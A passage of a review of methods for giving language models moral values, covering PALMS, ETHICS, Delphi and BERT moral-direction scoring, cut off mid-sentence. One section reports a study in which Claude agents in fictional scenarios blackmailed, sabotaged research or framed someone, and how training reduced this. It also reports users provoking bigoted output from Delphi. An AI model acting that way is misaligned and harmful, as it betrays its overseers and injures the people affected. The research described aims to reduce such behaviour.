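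The finished answers were between 40 and 340 words long. The writing guidelines called for an encyclopedic style, without anecdotes, feelings or the first person. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers wrote the answers herself. The resulting model wrote less well and tended to give more biased answers.

The fifth step, fine-tuning, went through the 80 pairs twice. With four pairs in each batch, the largest model was updated only 40 times. Unlike the loss above, this one also counted the question tokens, at a tenth of the weight of the answer tokens.

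To evaluate the models, Solaiman and Dennison wrote five new questions per category and sampled three answers to each, or 120 answers per model. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the position statement, without knowing which model had produced it. A program called the Perspective API estimated how likely readers were to find the answer toxic. They tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each in three versions: the base model, the PALMS version, and a control fine-tuned on 100 neutral snippets from books and Wikipedia.

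In the last step, developers use a separate validation set to look for the model's weaknesses, revise the positions, questions or answers, and train again. Solaiman and Dennison completed one such round before the final test.

### What changed in GPT-3

The PALMS versions received better ratings in every category. These are the averages for the largest model:

| Category | Base GPT-3 | After PALMS | Gain |
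|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

The mean score across categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92, a large change on a five-point scale, though each category's mean comes from only 15 answers per model. When asked who the most beautiful person is, base GPT-3 described an old man without a wife, while the PALMS version answered that it depends on whom you ask.

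Answers with better ratings weren't always safe. One test question was written from the point of view of a child whose teacher was sexually abusing them. The base model told the child not to question the teacher. The PALMS version recognised the abuse and suggested people to tell, but also said that the child should be grateful to have a choice.

The effect on ratings grew with model size. Toxicity showed a similar pattern, with the largest base model scoring highest on average and the largest PALMS version scoring lowest. The control models came in between, so training on well-written text probably accounts for part of the improvement.

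Other abilities hardly declined. Solaiman and Dennison say the fine-tuned model scored within 1 per cent of the base model on 12 of 18 capability tests, but their full list of scores shows 11, with six more within two percentage points. The largest change was a fall in six-digit addition, from 78.64 to 76.55 per cent. A bigger moral dataset might do more damage, but developers can mix it with ordinary tasks. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, report that this preserved general performance.

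The results on social bias were more mixed. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases such as "Muslims are" and looked for the most common descriptive word. After fine-tuning, the largest model's top word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", which removed a reference to Islamism but introduced a new bias. Two smaller PALMS versions produced "Isil" and "Terrorism". One version gave "Tomboy" for women, and another gave "Intelligence" for Jewish people. A single top word is a crude measure, but these were the only bias tests that didn't use the question-answer format of the training data, and they showed the least consistent improvement.

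Solaiman and Dennison describe their positions as shaped by a US perspective, US law and industry priorities, and do not claim they are universal. The ratings therefore measure how closely the model followed those positions, and someone who rejected a position could consider a higher rating a worse result.

### Are 80 pairs really enough?

According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the 80 pairs took up about 120 kilobytes, or about one five-millionth of the size of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training data. The experiment supports a narrower claim than that a few dozen examples can give a model new values.

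All 40 rated test questions had the same format as the training pairs and fell into the same eight categories. Solaiman and Dennison say that 34 of them had no similar question in the training set. But the category with the largest gain included test questions about ugly characteristics, the most beautiful person and how to make classmates like you, and the training set had pairs on beauty and likeability.

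The smallest gains were on sexual activity and terrorism, and none of the five training pairs printed in the paper concerns either subject. Health started almost as high as terrorism and gained 1.36 points, so lack of room for improvement doesn't explain the difference. The formula for $K$ would predict roughly this result if the training pairs don't cover the two subjects, but the unpublished pairs could cover them.

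Some of the gain may instead come from learning to give calm, relevant answers. The control models don't rule this out, because they were trained on passages rather than answers to questions, and a base model often fails to answer a question at all. This could explain much of the gain, since 70 of the 80 pairs were on broad subjects. A better control would use 80 equally well-written pairs with neutral positions or, as Solaiman and Dennison suggest, opposite ones. They also ask whether placing the examples in the prompt would have worked as well, but they didn't test this.

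Solaiman and Dennison estimated the minimum number of pairs from early trials, in which performance levelled off at about 60 samples. Those trials measured punctuation, whether the model answered the question, and whether its answers were the right length, so they don't establish a minimum for learning a moral position. Models of every size were trained on the same 80 pairs, so the results do not show that larger models need fewer, as Solaiman and Dennison suggest they do.

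So few pairs most likely worked because GPT-3 already had the relevant material. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that it was extrapolating from similar text in its pretraining data. This fits the evidence that most of a model's moral structure exists before tuning. It also implies that the procedure may work less well for cultures that the pretraining data under-represent, a limit Solaiman and Dennison add in the published version of the paper.

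Later work on other kinds of questions is consistent with this. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that performance on factual questions peaked at 240 training examples and often declined with more. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* found that data to which a model already assigned high probability usually led to more robust improvements than data that resembled the target task.

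Small sets seem to work less well when the model has to tell similar cases apart. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) used LoRA to train two models on people's judgements about dividing resources. Phi-4-14B scored better on some tasks, but only because it settled on the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair divisions from unfair ones. Gemma-3-27B lost more than 40 per cent of its accuracy on tasks that involved comparisons. The study attributes this to the small size of current datasets, not to fine-tuning in general.

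By contrast, *Geometry of Values* reports that small Llama models trained with LoRA to follow a value stance chose the option that fitted the stance in more than 98 per cent of new synthetic dilemmas and more than 90 per cent of human-written ones. Fine-tuning also removed the strong effect of the options' position on the models' choices. In this task, a single ranking of two values settles every case, whereas fairness judgements depend on the details of each division.

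### Answers that give reasons

The PALMS answer about beauty gives reasons for its position, but Solaiman and Dennison didn't compare it with an answer that only states the position. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), while trying to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional scenarios. In these scenarios, the model acts as an autonomous agent and has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average.

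The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant still behaved well in all of them, but it discussed its ethical reasons more often. Extended thinking was off, so these reasons appeared in the text visible to the user. Training on the best of these datasets reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

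In a different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. Three million tokens of this advice reduced the rate to roughly 1 per cent, as did about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. Three million tokens is still about a hundred times as much text as in PALMS, assuming four characters per token.

This is better evidence of a general change than the PALMS ratings, because the training and test situations differed so much. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like those in the test lowered the rate measured there but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. A developer who relied on test questions close to the training data would have missed this lack of broader improvement.

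However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the extra instructions also asked for transparency and respect for human decisions. The new transcripts may therefore have contained better principles as well as more explanation. In the advice dataset, the most important step was the last one, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent. The unrevised answers presumably included some explanation too, so the quality of the explanation appears to matter a great deal. All of these tests were on Anthropic's models, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results.

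They also found that documents work better than question-answer pairs for teaching Claude what its constitution says. Models trained on documents about the constitution recalled it more accurately and made up less than models trained on the same content in chat form. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

Evidence on whether explanations help in classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label, is mixed. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned models to judge the quality of conversations. When judging how natural a conversation was, models trained on labels with explanations did better than those trained on labels alone in all but one comparison, including on datasets they hadn't trained on. But *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), which fine-tuned a Llama model on value questions from China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, found no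 overall benefit from adding rationales or descriptions of the values, and left both out of the final system. The paper suggests that the extra text added noise.

Explanations may help most when the model has to apply a principle in an unfamiliar situation, and least when it only has to reproduce a label. That would fit the Claude and PlurVA results, but not the conversation quality result. A fairer test would give two models the same questions and verdicts, with sound reasons for one and irrelevant text of the same length for the other.

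## What does training on a very large set of moral judgements add?

PALMS trained GPT-3 on positions that two researchers had written down. Another approach is to fine-tune a model on many people's judgements about everyday situations and let it learn the patterns. The best-known projects of this kind are ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples, and Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million.

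### ETHICS and its five parts

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, which tests how well language models predict moral judgements that most people share. Four of its five parts draw on theories in moral philosophy. In the justice part, a model judges whether reasons for treating someone differently, and claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z", are reasonable. The deontology part covers duties that come from requests and roles. If someone asks you to walk their dog, you can reasonably refuse because the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago, but not because the neighbours don't walk theirs. In the virtue part, the model decides whether a trait such as "rude" fits a character's behaviour. In the utilitarianism part, it ranks experiences by how pleasant they are. In the fifth part, commonsense morality, it predicts whether a narrator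 clearly should not have done something.

These questions are clear-cut by design. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing, had crowdworkers relabel the examples, and discarded those with low agreement. The longer commonsense stories come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and each story needed at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. All the annotators were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, though annotators in India agreed with 93.9 per cent of the commonsense labels. *JETHICS* (2025) is a Japanese counterpart with about 78,000 examples in the same five categories.

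Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned four models on roughly 14,000 to 28,000 examples per part and compared them with GPT-3, a far larger model prompted with only a few demonstrations. Each cell in the table gives the percentage correct on the ordinary test set, followed by the percentage correct on a hard test set. The hard set went through a filter meant to remove examples that a model can solve from superficial cues in the wording.

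| Part | Random guessing | GPT-3, few-shot | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 / 6.3 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 26.0 / 7.6 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 56.7 / 38.0 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 / 6.3 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 38.8 / 10.3 | 44.2 / 13.6 | 60.3 / 30.8 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue | 8.2 / 8.2 | 18.2 / 9.5 | 33.1 / 8.6 | 40.6 / 13.5 | 53.0 / 25.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
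| Utilitarianism | 50.0 / 50.0 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 73.4 / 44.9 | 74.6 / 49.1 | 79.5 / 62.9 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 / 50.0 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 86.5 / 48.7 | 88.5 / 51.1 | 90.4 / 63.4 | 85.1 / 59.0 |
| Average | 24.2 / 24.2 | 39.3 / 32.3 | 51.6 / 24.0 | 56.1 / 27.7 | 68.0 / 44.1 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

The scores for justice, deontology and virtue look low partly because a model gets credit only if it classifies every item in a group of related examples correctly. Groups in the justice part have four items, so guessing succeeds one time in sixteen. If errors were independent, GPT-3's 15.2 per cent on justice would correspond to about 62 per cent on single items, and ALBERT-xxlarge's 59.9 per cent to about 88 per cent.

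On the ordinary test, every fine-tuned model had a higher average than GPT-3. On the hard test, both BERT models fell behind GPT-3, which had the best commonsense score. BERT-base dropped from 86.5 to 48.7 per cent on commonsense morality, slightly below chance, so much of what it had learned was probably cues in the wording. A model that has seen only a few demonstrations has little chance to learn such cues. However, filters like the one used to make the hard test tend to remove examples that are easy for trained classifiers, which may lower fine-tuned models' scores more than GPT-3's.

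The models' grasp of well-being was also patchy. For the utilitarianism part, a model learns to give each scenario $s$ a number $U(s)$, and training lowers the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(U(s_1) - U(s_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $s_1$ is the scenario that people found more pleasant. RoBERTa-large ranked 79.5 per cent of the ordinary pairs correctly. Yet it gave winning $100,000 a value of 15.2 and winning $101,101 a value of 11.5. Putting these into the formula gives a probability of about 98 per cent that the smaller prize is the more pleasant. The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth as preferable to being in a severe car accident.

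The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which questions were contested. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 further stories on which Reddit users had split, and checked whether the models were less certain about these than about the clear-cut ones. Given one story of each kind, RoBERTa-large was less certain about the contested one 69 per cent of the time, BERT-large 58 per cent and ALBERT-xxlarge 56 per cent, where guessing would give 50. These weak results aren't surprising, as the models' training data contained no examples of disagreement.

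### How Delphi's makers got to 1.7 million judgements

Hendrycks and colleagues described their dataset as large enough to test a model's understanding of ethics but too small to instil it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues tried to instil it by training a model called Delphi on more than ten times as much data. They built Delphi mostly at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, described it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), and published a later version of the work in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

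The training data is called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 1.5 million of its examples derive from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset built around rules of thumb that crowdworkers wrote about everyday situations, many of them taken from Reddit. Each rule joins a judgement to an action, as in "It is kind to protect the feelings of others". Another 144,000 examples come from Moral Stories, a set of short narratives with a moral and an immoral action. A further 28,000 come from Social Bias Frames, a collection of social media posts labelled for offensiveness, and 21,000 come from the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS.

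The 1.7 million items are training examples, and several can come from the same human opinion. For example, a program can use the rule about protecting feelings to produce the original statement, with the answer "yes, it is kind", and a reversed one ("It is rude to protect the feelings of others"), with the answer "no, it is kind". The action can also appear alone, as a question, or with a situation or an intention added. Jiang and colleagues also varied the punctuation, capitals and grammar so that Delphi would cope with untidy input. These variations help a model handle different phrasings but add no new moral information.

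Delphi gives its answers in several formats:

- In the yes/no format, it agrees or disagrees with a statement. For "women cannot be scientists", the answer is "no, women can".
- In the free-form format, it labels an action as good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a few words. Driving a friend to the airport without bringing your licence is "irresponsible".
- In the comparison format, it picks the more acceptable of two actions. The data for this came from a fifth source, Scruples, and the 2025 version leaves the format out.

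Delphi started from Unicorn, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model that had been trained further on questions about everyday facts. Moral judgements often depend on such facts. To see why a child shouldn't touch an electric socket with a coin, a model has to know that the child could get a shock. Training on the Norm Bank then took 400,000 updates of 16 examples each, compared with 40 updates for the largest PALMS model.

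### How much the extra data helped

Both versions of the paper report that Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of unseen Norm Bank examples and GPT-3 on 60.2 per cent. This comparison favours Delphi, because GPT-3 was given no demonstrations. The 2025 version also reports that GPT-3 scored 82.8 per cent with demonstrations (the researchers tried 3 and 30), which reduces the gap from 33 points to 10. GPT-4 scored 79.5 per cent without demonstrations, less than the much older GPT-3 scored with them. So a high score probably depends on knowing how these particular annotators tend to answer, as well as on moral understanding.

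The 92.8 per cent is the share of Delphi's answers to 1,000 test examples that a majority of three crowdworkers judged plausible. This is a reasonable check for clear-cut questions, but people could find two opposite answers to a contested question plausible, so a model could pass without matching the original judgement.

Jiang and colleagues also trained Delphi on smaller portions of the data. With 0.1 per cent of it, about 1,700 examples, accuracy was already 86.9 per cent. With all of it, accuracy was 93.2 per cent (this differs from 92.8 presumably because the scoring was different). A thousand times as much data therefore roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1 to 6.8 per cent. The gain is worthwhile, but most of the performance came from the first few thousand examples and what the model had learned before them.

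The kind of training example also affected accuracy. One set contained only simple actions such as "speaking", while another mixed these with more detailed ones such as "speaking loudly in a library". The mixed set led to 89.7 per cent accuracy and the simple set to 87.1, even though the mixed set was one-seventh the size. This suggests collecting judgements about situations where a detail changes the answer before adding more judgements about simple actions.

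### Small changes to a situation

Delphi's most impressive results are on such details. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It labelled mowing the lawn late at night rude, but okay if you live in the middle of nowhere. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this ability systematically, and Delphi's accuracy was 16.1 per cent higher than GPT-3's. When added context made people judge an action more or less favourably, Delphi's judgement always moved in the same direction, and in 74.5 per cent of cases it also matched the size of the change.

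Delphi did less well on an outside test, MoralExceptQA, a set of scenarios about breaking rules. It was barely more accurate than always answering "no", and in almost all its errors it rejected an acceptable exception. The scenarios are longer, and whether an exception is justified depends on the rule's purpose and who would lose if it were broken. Delphi may have learned how particular phrases usually change a verdict without learning to weigh harms and benefits in an unfamiliar case.

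Members of the public found other weaknesses soon after Delphi went online in October 2021. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* lists Delphi's answers about spending money on Christmas presents for your own children. Delphi called $15 reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million okay, and $15 billion wasteful. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable. In Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, Delphi's makers acknowledge that it struggled with unlawful acts, and say that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light. The added context of being in a hurry made Delphi too lenient, the opposite of its mistake on MoralExceptQA.

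Visitors also got it to make racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, as Carnegie Council recounts. Within days the website had a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept conditions before asking anything.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social identities into sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3 per cent of the 8,094 cases, most often for poor, homeless and lower-class people. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, the rate fell to 0.2 per cent, so some of the errors may describe an unfair world rather than endorse it. The researchers then had annotators correct Delphi's answers to about 78,000 questions from the public, and added these to the training data for a new version, Delphi+. Its error rates on the two kinds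 of sentence were 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. A fairly small amount of data aimed at known failures thus removed nearly half of the bias that remained after training on 1.7 million general examples.

### Whose judgements Delphi learned

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, investigated what general principles Delphi had learned from these particular cases. They rewrote three standard psychological questionnaires as statements that Delphi could label, often with several versions of each item.

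On the first questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave more weight to individual autonomy than to religious or communal values. On the second, based on moral foundations theory, care and fairness scored highest and loyalty lowest. The third measures two sides of utilitarianism. Delphi's answers fully supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important but never supported harming someone for the greater good. As Fraser and colleagues had expected, these priorities broadly matched those of young, English-speaking North Americans. The annotators, where the source datasets describe them, fit the usual profile of US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who are younger, better educated, poorer and more often white than the US population overall.

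The match is fairly convincing but has some caveats. Delphi agreed with every statement in one part of the moral foundations questionnaire, so Fraser and colleagues had to score how reliably it rejected mild opposites such as "Sometimes I can be ashamed of my country's history". That score partly measures how well a model handles words like "sometimes". They also didn't test T5, Delphi's underlying model, which had learned from large amounts of English text and might have shown similar priorities before any training on annotators' judgements.

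Jiang and colleagues accept the main point. In the 2025 version, they describe Delphi as predicting the moral judgements of US participants, and say that its data came mostly from educated white crowdworkers. They add their own example, that Delphi labels eating with your left hand in India as normal, though many people there consider it unclean. Their reply makes clear whose views Delphi represents, but doesn't make the model suitable for anyone else. They say that future data should come from a broader, ideally worldwide, population.

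### Can an average of judgements be a moral verdict?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, raise objections that better sampling wouldn't resolve. They call models of this kind "unsafe at any accuracy". A model that perfectly predicted which judgement $j$ people give in a situation $s$ would have learned only $p(j \mid s)$, what one population would have said at one time. They see ethics as a continuing public argument in which people come to reject norms they used to accept. An average of present opinions can't replace that argument, and a machine that gives verdicts may discourage it.

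In reply, Jiang and colleagues cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that found important similarities between people's moral systems. This is a good response to the claim that a model has nothing general to learn, but it doesn't answer the objection about averages. Although agreement across societies makes a prediction more stable, a widely shared judgement can still be mistaken, and on contested questions there may be no shared judgement to predict.

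In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases, which is roughly what Delphi does. He later argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgements. Jiang and colleagues built a second system, Delphi-Hybrid, on this idea. It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgements of them, adds judgements from rules such as "do not kill", and keeps the largest and most consistent set. Accuracy rose by 3.7 per cent on morally charged questions that had been difficult for Delphi, but fell by 2.0 per cent on the Norm Bank.

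This shows that a principle can override the crowd's judgement in a working system, so Delphi's makers did not simply treat the average judgement as right. But someone has to choose the principles, and they had trained the model on examples partly to keep their own values out of it as far as possible. They took the principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert and say that using them is not an endorsement.

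Researchers also disagree about whether Delphi describes or prescribes. Jiang and colleagues present it as descriptive, but Talat and colleagues argue that "It's rude" is a judgement about how people ought to behave, whatever Delphi's makers intend. In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of their critique, they note that Jiang and colleagues had named "Judge" as the last of four stages in a machine ethics system. Jiang and colleagues are more careful in the 2025 version of the Delphi paper, where they state that Delphi isn't ready to be an authority on how to live and that they don't endorse the Norm Bank's judgements by releasing it.

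Talat and colleagues seem to go too far in claiming that no such model can avoid being normative. A model could be made to give descriptive answers, such as "Most of the US crowdworkers would call this rude." But Delphi wasn't made to answer this way, and a disclaimer on a website does not change the wording of its answers. Its makers also used its verdicts to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and so treated predictions about people as a standard to follow.

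Another complaint is that many of the labels aren't moral. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is a matter of health. Its answer to both a pregnant woman and a Mormon drinking coffee was "you shouldn't", which mixes medical advice with a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues say they included a wide range of social norms because psychologists have found no clear line between morality and convention. That justifies including table manners, but hardly allergies. This matters for steering because if a model learns one scale for "unhealthy", "impolite" and "wrong", users can't tell which is meant.

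Talat and colleagues also argue that a model can't be held responsible for its verdicts. The 2025 version doesn't answer this objection, since it leaves open whether a better successor should ever advise people directly. The objection applies equally to a chat assistant that gives moral advice.

### Moral-judgement models after general assistants

The preprint reported more than four million queries to Delphi's public demo. People can now put such questions to a general assistant. Unlike Delphi, which gives short answers, an assistant can ask for missing facts, explain its reasons or apply a policy stated in the prompt. It can also present more than one view, as the 2022 system AiSocrates was designed to do. Jiang and colleagues themselves conclude that future systems need to go beyond simple inputs and outputs. Training on the full spread of people's opinions is another alternative to a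 single verdict.

Delphi has been more useful as a component of other systems. Researchers, including some of its makers, have used it to keep software agents from harmful actions in text-based games and to make chatbots safer. It is also a good starting point for related tasks. After further training on only 100 examples for each part of ETHICS, Delphi outperformed Unicorn and T5 with the same training by a relative 2.5 to 100.9 per cent. Researchers in 2026 still use labels from Social Chemistry, one of Delphi's training datasets, to score general models.

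It is unclear whether Delphi would still beat a current assistant on Delphi's own test. The newest general model in the 2025 comparison is GPT-4, from 2023, which scored 79.5 per cent without demonstrations. A developer who needs to reproduce a particular group of annotators' answers may still do best by fine-tuning on those answers, and Delphi's results suggest starting with a few thousand varied examples.

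## What can fill-in-the-blank sentences reveal about a model's morals, and can they change them?

Delphi's makers collected judgements and trained a model to reproduce them. Research with cloze prompts starts from the associations a model has picked up from ordinary text. If a model completes "Stealing is ___" with "wrong", perhaps a researcher can read its morals like entries in a database and correct any entry that seems mistaken. The idea comes from research on factual knowledge in language models.

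### The LAMA method

Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, describe a knowledge base as a store of facts, each written as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). People have to do a lot of work to design its categories and maintain it, and most knowledge bases have large gaps. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked how far a language model could do the same job without that work.

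For the LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) test, researchers write a template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". They fill in the subject and leave the object blank. The model gives each of about 21,000 words a probability of filling the blank, and the researchers check how high the correct answer ranks. They don't train the model further, and they use only answers that are a single token long.

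The best model, BERT-large, ranked the correct answer first for 32.3 per cent of the about 34,000 Wikidata facts in the largest collection. A conventional program that extracted facts from Wikipedia sentences, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8 per cent. BERT-large did much better on relations with one answer per subject, such as capital cities (74.5 per cent), than on those where a subject can have several answers and an answer can have several subjects (24.3 per cent).

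Moral associations are more like this second type. For "Birds have ___", the dataset's answer was "feathers", but BERT-large ranked "wings" and "nests" higher. Before ranking, Petroni and colleagues removed the other answers their data listed as correct, but no list contains everything true of birds. "Stealing is ___" is even harder to score, because "wrong", "illegal", "risky" and "common" are all reasonable completions and only the first is clearly a moral judgement.

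### A moral score for a sentence

One solution is to ignore most of the vocabulary and compare two opposite words. For an unfinished sentence $x$, the score is

$$m(x) = \ln \frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)}$$

Suppose a model gives "right" a probability of 0.03 and "wrong" a probability of 0.06 after "Stealing is". The score is ln(0.03/0.06), or about −0.69. A score of zero would mean the two words were equally probable, and a positive score would mean "right" was more probable.

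The score leaves out the 91 per cent of the probability that goes to other words. It would be the same if the two words had probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0006, although such small probabilities would hardly amount to a moral judgement. The score also depends on how common each word is. If "Gardening is" had a score of −0.5, most of the −0.69 would have nothing to do with stealing. It's better to compare scores between sentences than to rely on a single score.

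A prompt can make moral words more probable. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* tested Llama-3.2-1B on phrases followed by neutral wording and found that words of approval or disapproval received only 2 to 16 per cent of the probability. Their share rose to between 31 and 63 per cent when the prompt began with two sentences that work much like demonstrations, saying that a sunny day at the beach is good and a flat tyre on the highway is bad.

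### BERT's moral direction

In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) applied LAMA to moral questions with the template "[action] is a ___ behaviour". The table gives some of BERT-large's top three completions, excluding "common", which the researchers removed because it came first for most neutral and positive actions. The last three columns are scores from −1 (don't) to 1 (do). The researchers computed the first by a different method, and the other two come from people who answered yes or no to questions such as "Should I steal money?"

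| Action | Completions | Computed score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing money | criminal, dangerous, risky | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Killing time | normal, criminal, natural | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harming strangers | dangerous, normal, natural | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | dangerous, normal, good | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | criminal, dangerous, good | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
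| Eating meat | dangerous, healthy, prohibited | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | dangerous, criminal, human | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | natural, dangerous, bad | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

Only some of the completions make sense. "Criminal" is a sensible completion for stealing money, and BERT gave it a probability of about 0.55. But "dangerous" appears for almost every action, including helping old people, and "normal" is the second choice for harming strangers. The words also provide no common scale for comparing actions.

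Schramowski and colleagues therefore looked at the model's internal representations instead of its words. They used SBERT, a version of BERT that turns a whole sentence into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. They took 54 verbs, from "murder" and "kill" to "compliment" and "smile", put each into ten questions such as "Is it okay to…?", and averaged the resulting points for each verb. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the direction $\mathbf{m}$ along which the verbs were most spread out. Harmful verbs lay towards one end and friendly ones towards the other. The score of any new phrase, with representation $\mathbf{u}$, is its position along this line:

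$$\text{score}(\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{m}$$

The researchers rescaled the scores so that "killing people" is at −1. In the table, eating meat scores almost as badly as eating humans. The researchers then compared the scores with the answers of 29 students in Darmstadt and 234 online participants from ten countries, and found correlations of 0.78 and 0.79. These are strong for a model not trained on moral labels, but they leave nearly 40 per cent of the variation in people's answers unexplained. Much of the agreement may come from telling very bad actions from good ones, because Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that scores within each of these groups were hard to predict.

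Human judgement also entered through the choice of verbs. The researchers used earlier results to help pick clearly positive and negative verbs, and added neutral ones. With random verbs, the main direction matched people's answers only moderately or not at all. BERT's representations contain information about what people approve of, but finding it requires knowing roughly what to look for.

The direction did work on longer sentences. Schramowski and colleagues took 966 pairs from the commonsense part of ETHICS in which a small change reverses the judgement, such as shooting at a person instead of a paper target. The score correctly identified the more acceptable sentence in 84.16 per cent of pairs, without training on the dataset.

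### Guiding another model's text

Schramowski and colleagues used the same score to steer a different model, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, as it writes. Before each new word, GPT-2 generates its most probable candidates. A filter adds each candidate to the text so far, scores the result with BERT's moral direction, and discards candidates that take the score below a threshold. It always keeps at least five for GPT-2 to choose from. The filter doesn't change GPT-2's weights or prompt.

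The test used 100,000 sentence openings, with ten continuations for each. For openings that were already toxic, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation 71 per cent of the time without the filter and 31 per cent with it, at a threshold of zero. For the other openings, the share fell from 29 to 7 per cent. With GPT-2's usual settings, the shares were 87 and 47 per cent. Part of the improvement over the usual settings came only from letting the model consider more candidate words. PPLM, a rival method tested on a tenth of the openings, reached 49 and 17 per cent.

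These figures come from the Perspective API, which also rated the PALMS models and measures rudeness rather than immorality. One opening was "I'm 99 percent sure it was someone being an", which GPT-2 tended to finish with an insult. With a strict threshold, one continuation was "angel in my life". This is more polite, but the sentence is no longer about someone behaving badly. A filter that scores what a sentence describes could block a news report about a murder as well as a text praising one.

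### Norms in different countries

BERT learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, so its moral direction probably reflects English-speaking cultures. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, tested whether English-language models also contain information about moral views elsewhere. They used World Values Survey data on 19 topics in 55 countries and Pew Research Center survey data on 8 topics in 40 countries. The topics include divorce, abortion, bribery and drinking alcohol.

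For GPT-2 and GPT-3, they started from a sentence such as "In [country] getting a divorce is" and compared opposite endings. Their score averages the log-ratio over five pairs:

$$MS(s) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \ln \frac{P(\text{last token of } s_i^+ \mid \text{the rest of } s_i^+)}{P(\text{last token of } s_i^- \mid \text{the rest of } s_i^-)}$$

Here $s_i^+$ is the sentence with a positive ending and $s_i^-$ is the same sentence with the matching negative ending. The pairs are "right" and "wrong", "ethical" and "unethical", "morally good" and "morally bad", "ethically right" and "ethically wrong", and "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". Averaging over the pairs makes the result depend less on any one word. The last pair doesn't fit the formula well because both sentences end in "justifiable", so the formula compares how probable that word is after "always" and after "never",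 rather than how probable "always" and "never" are.

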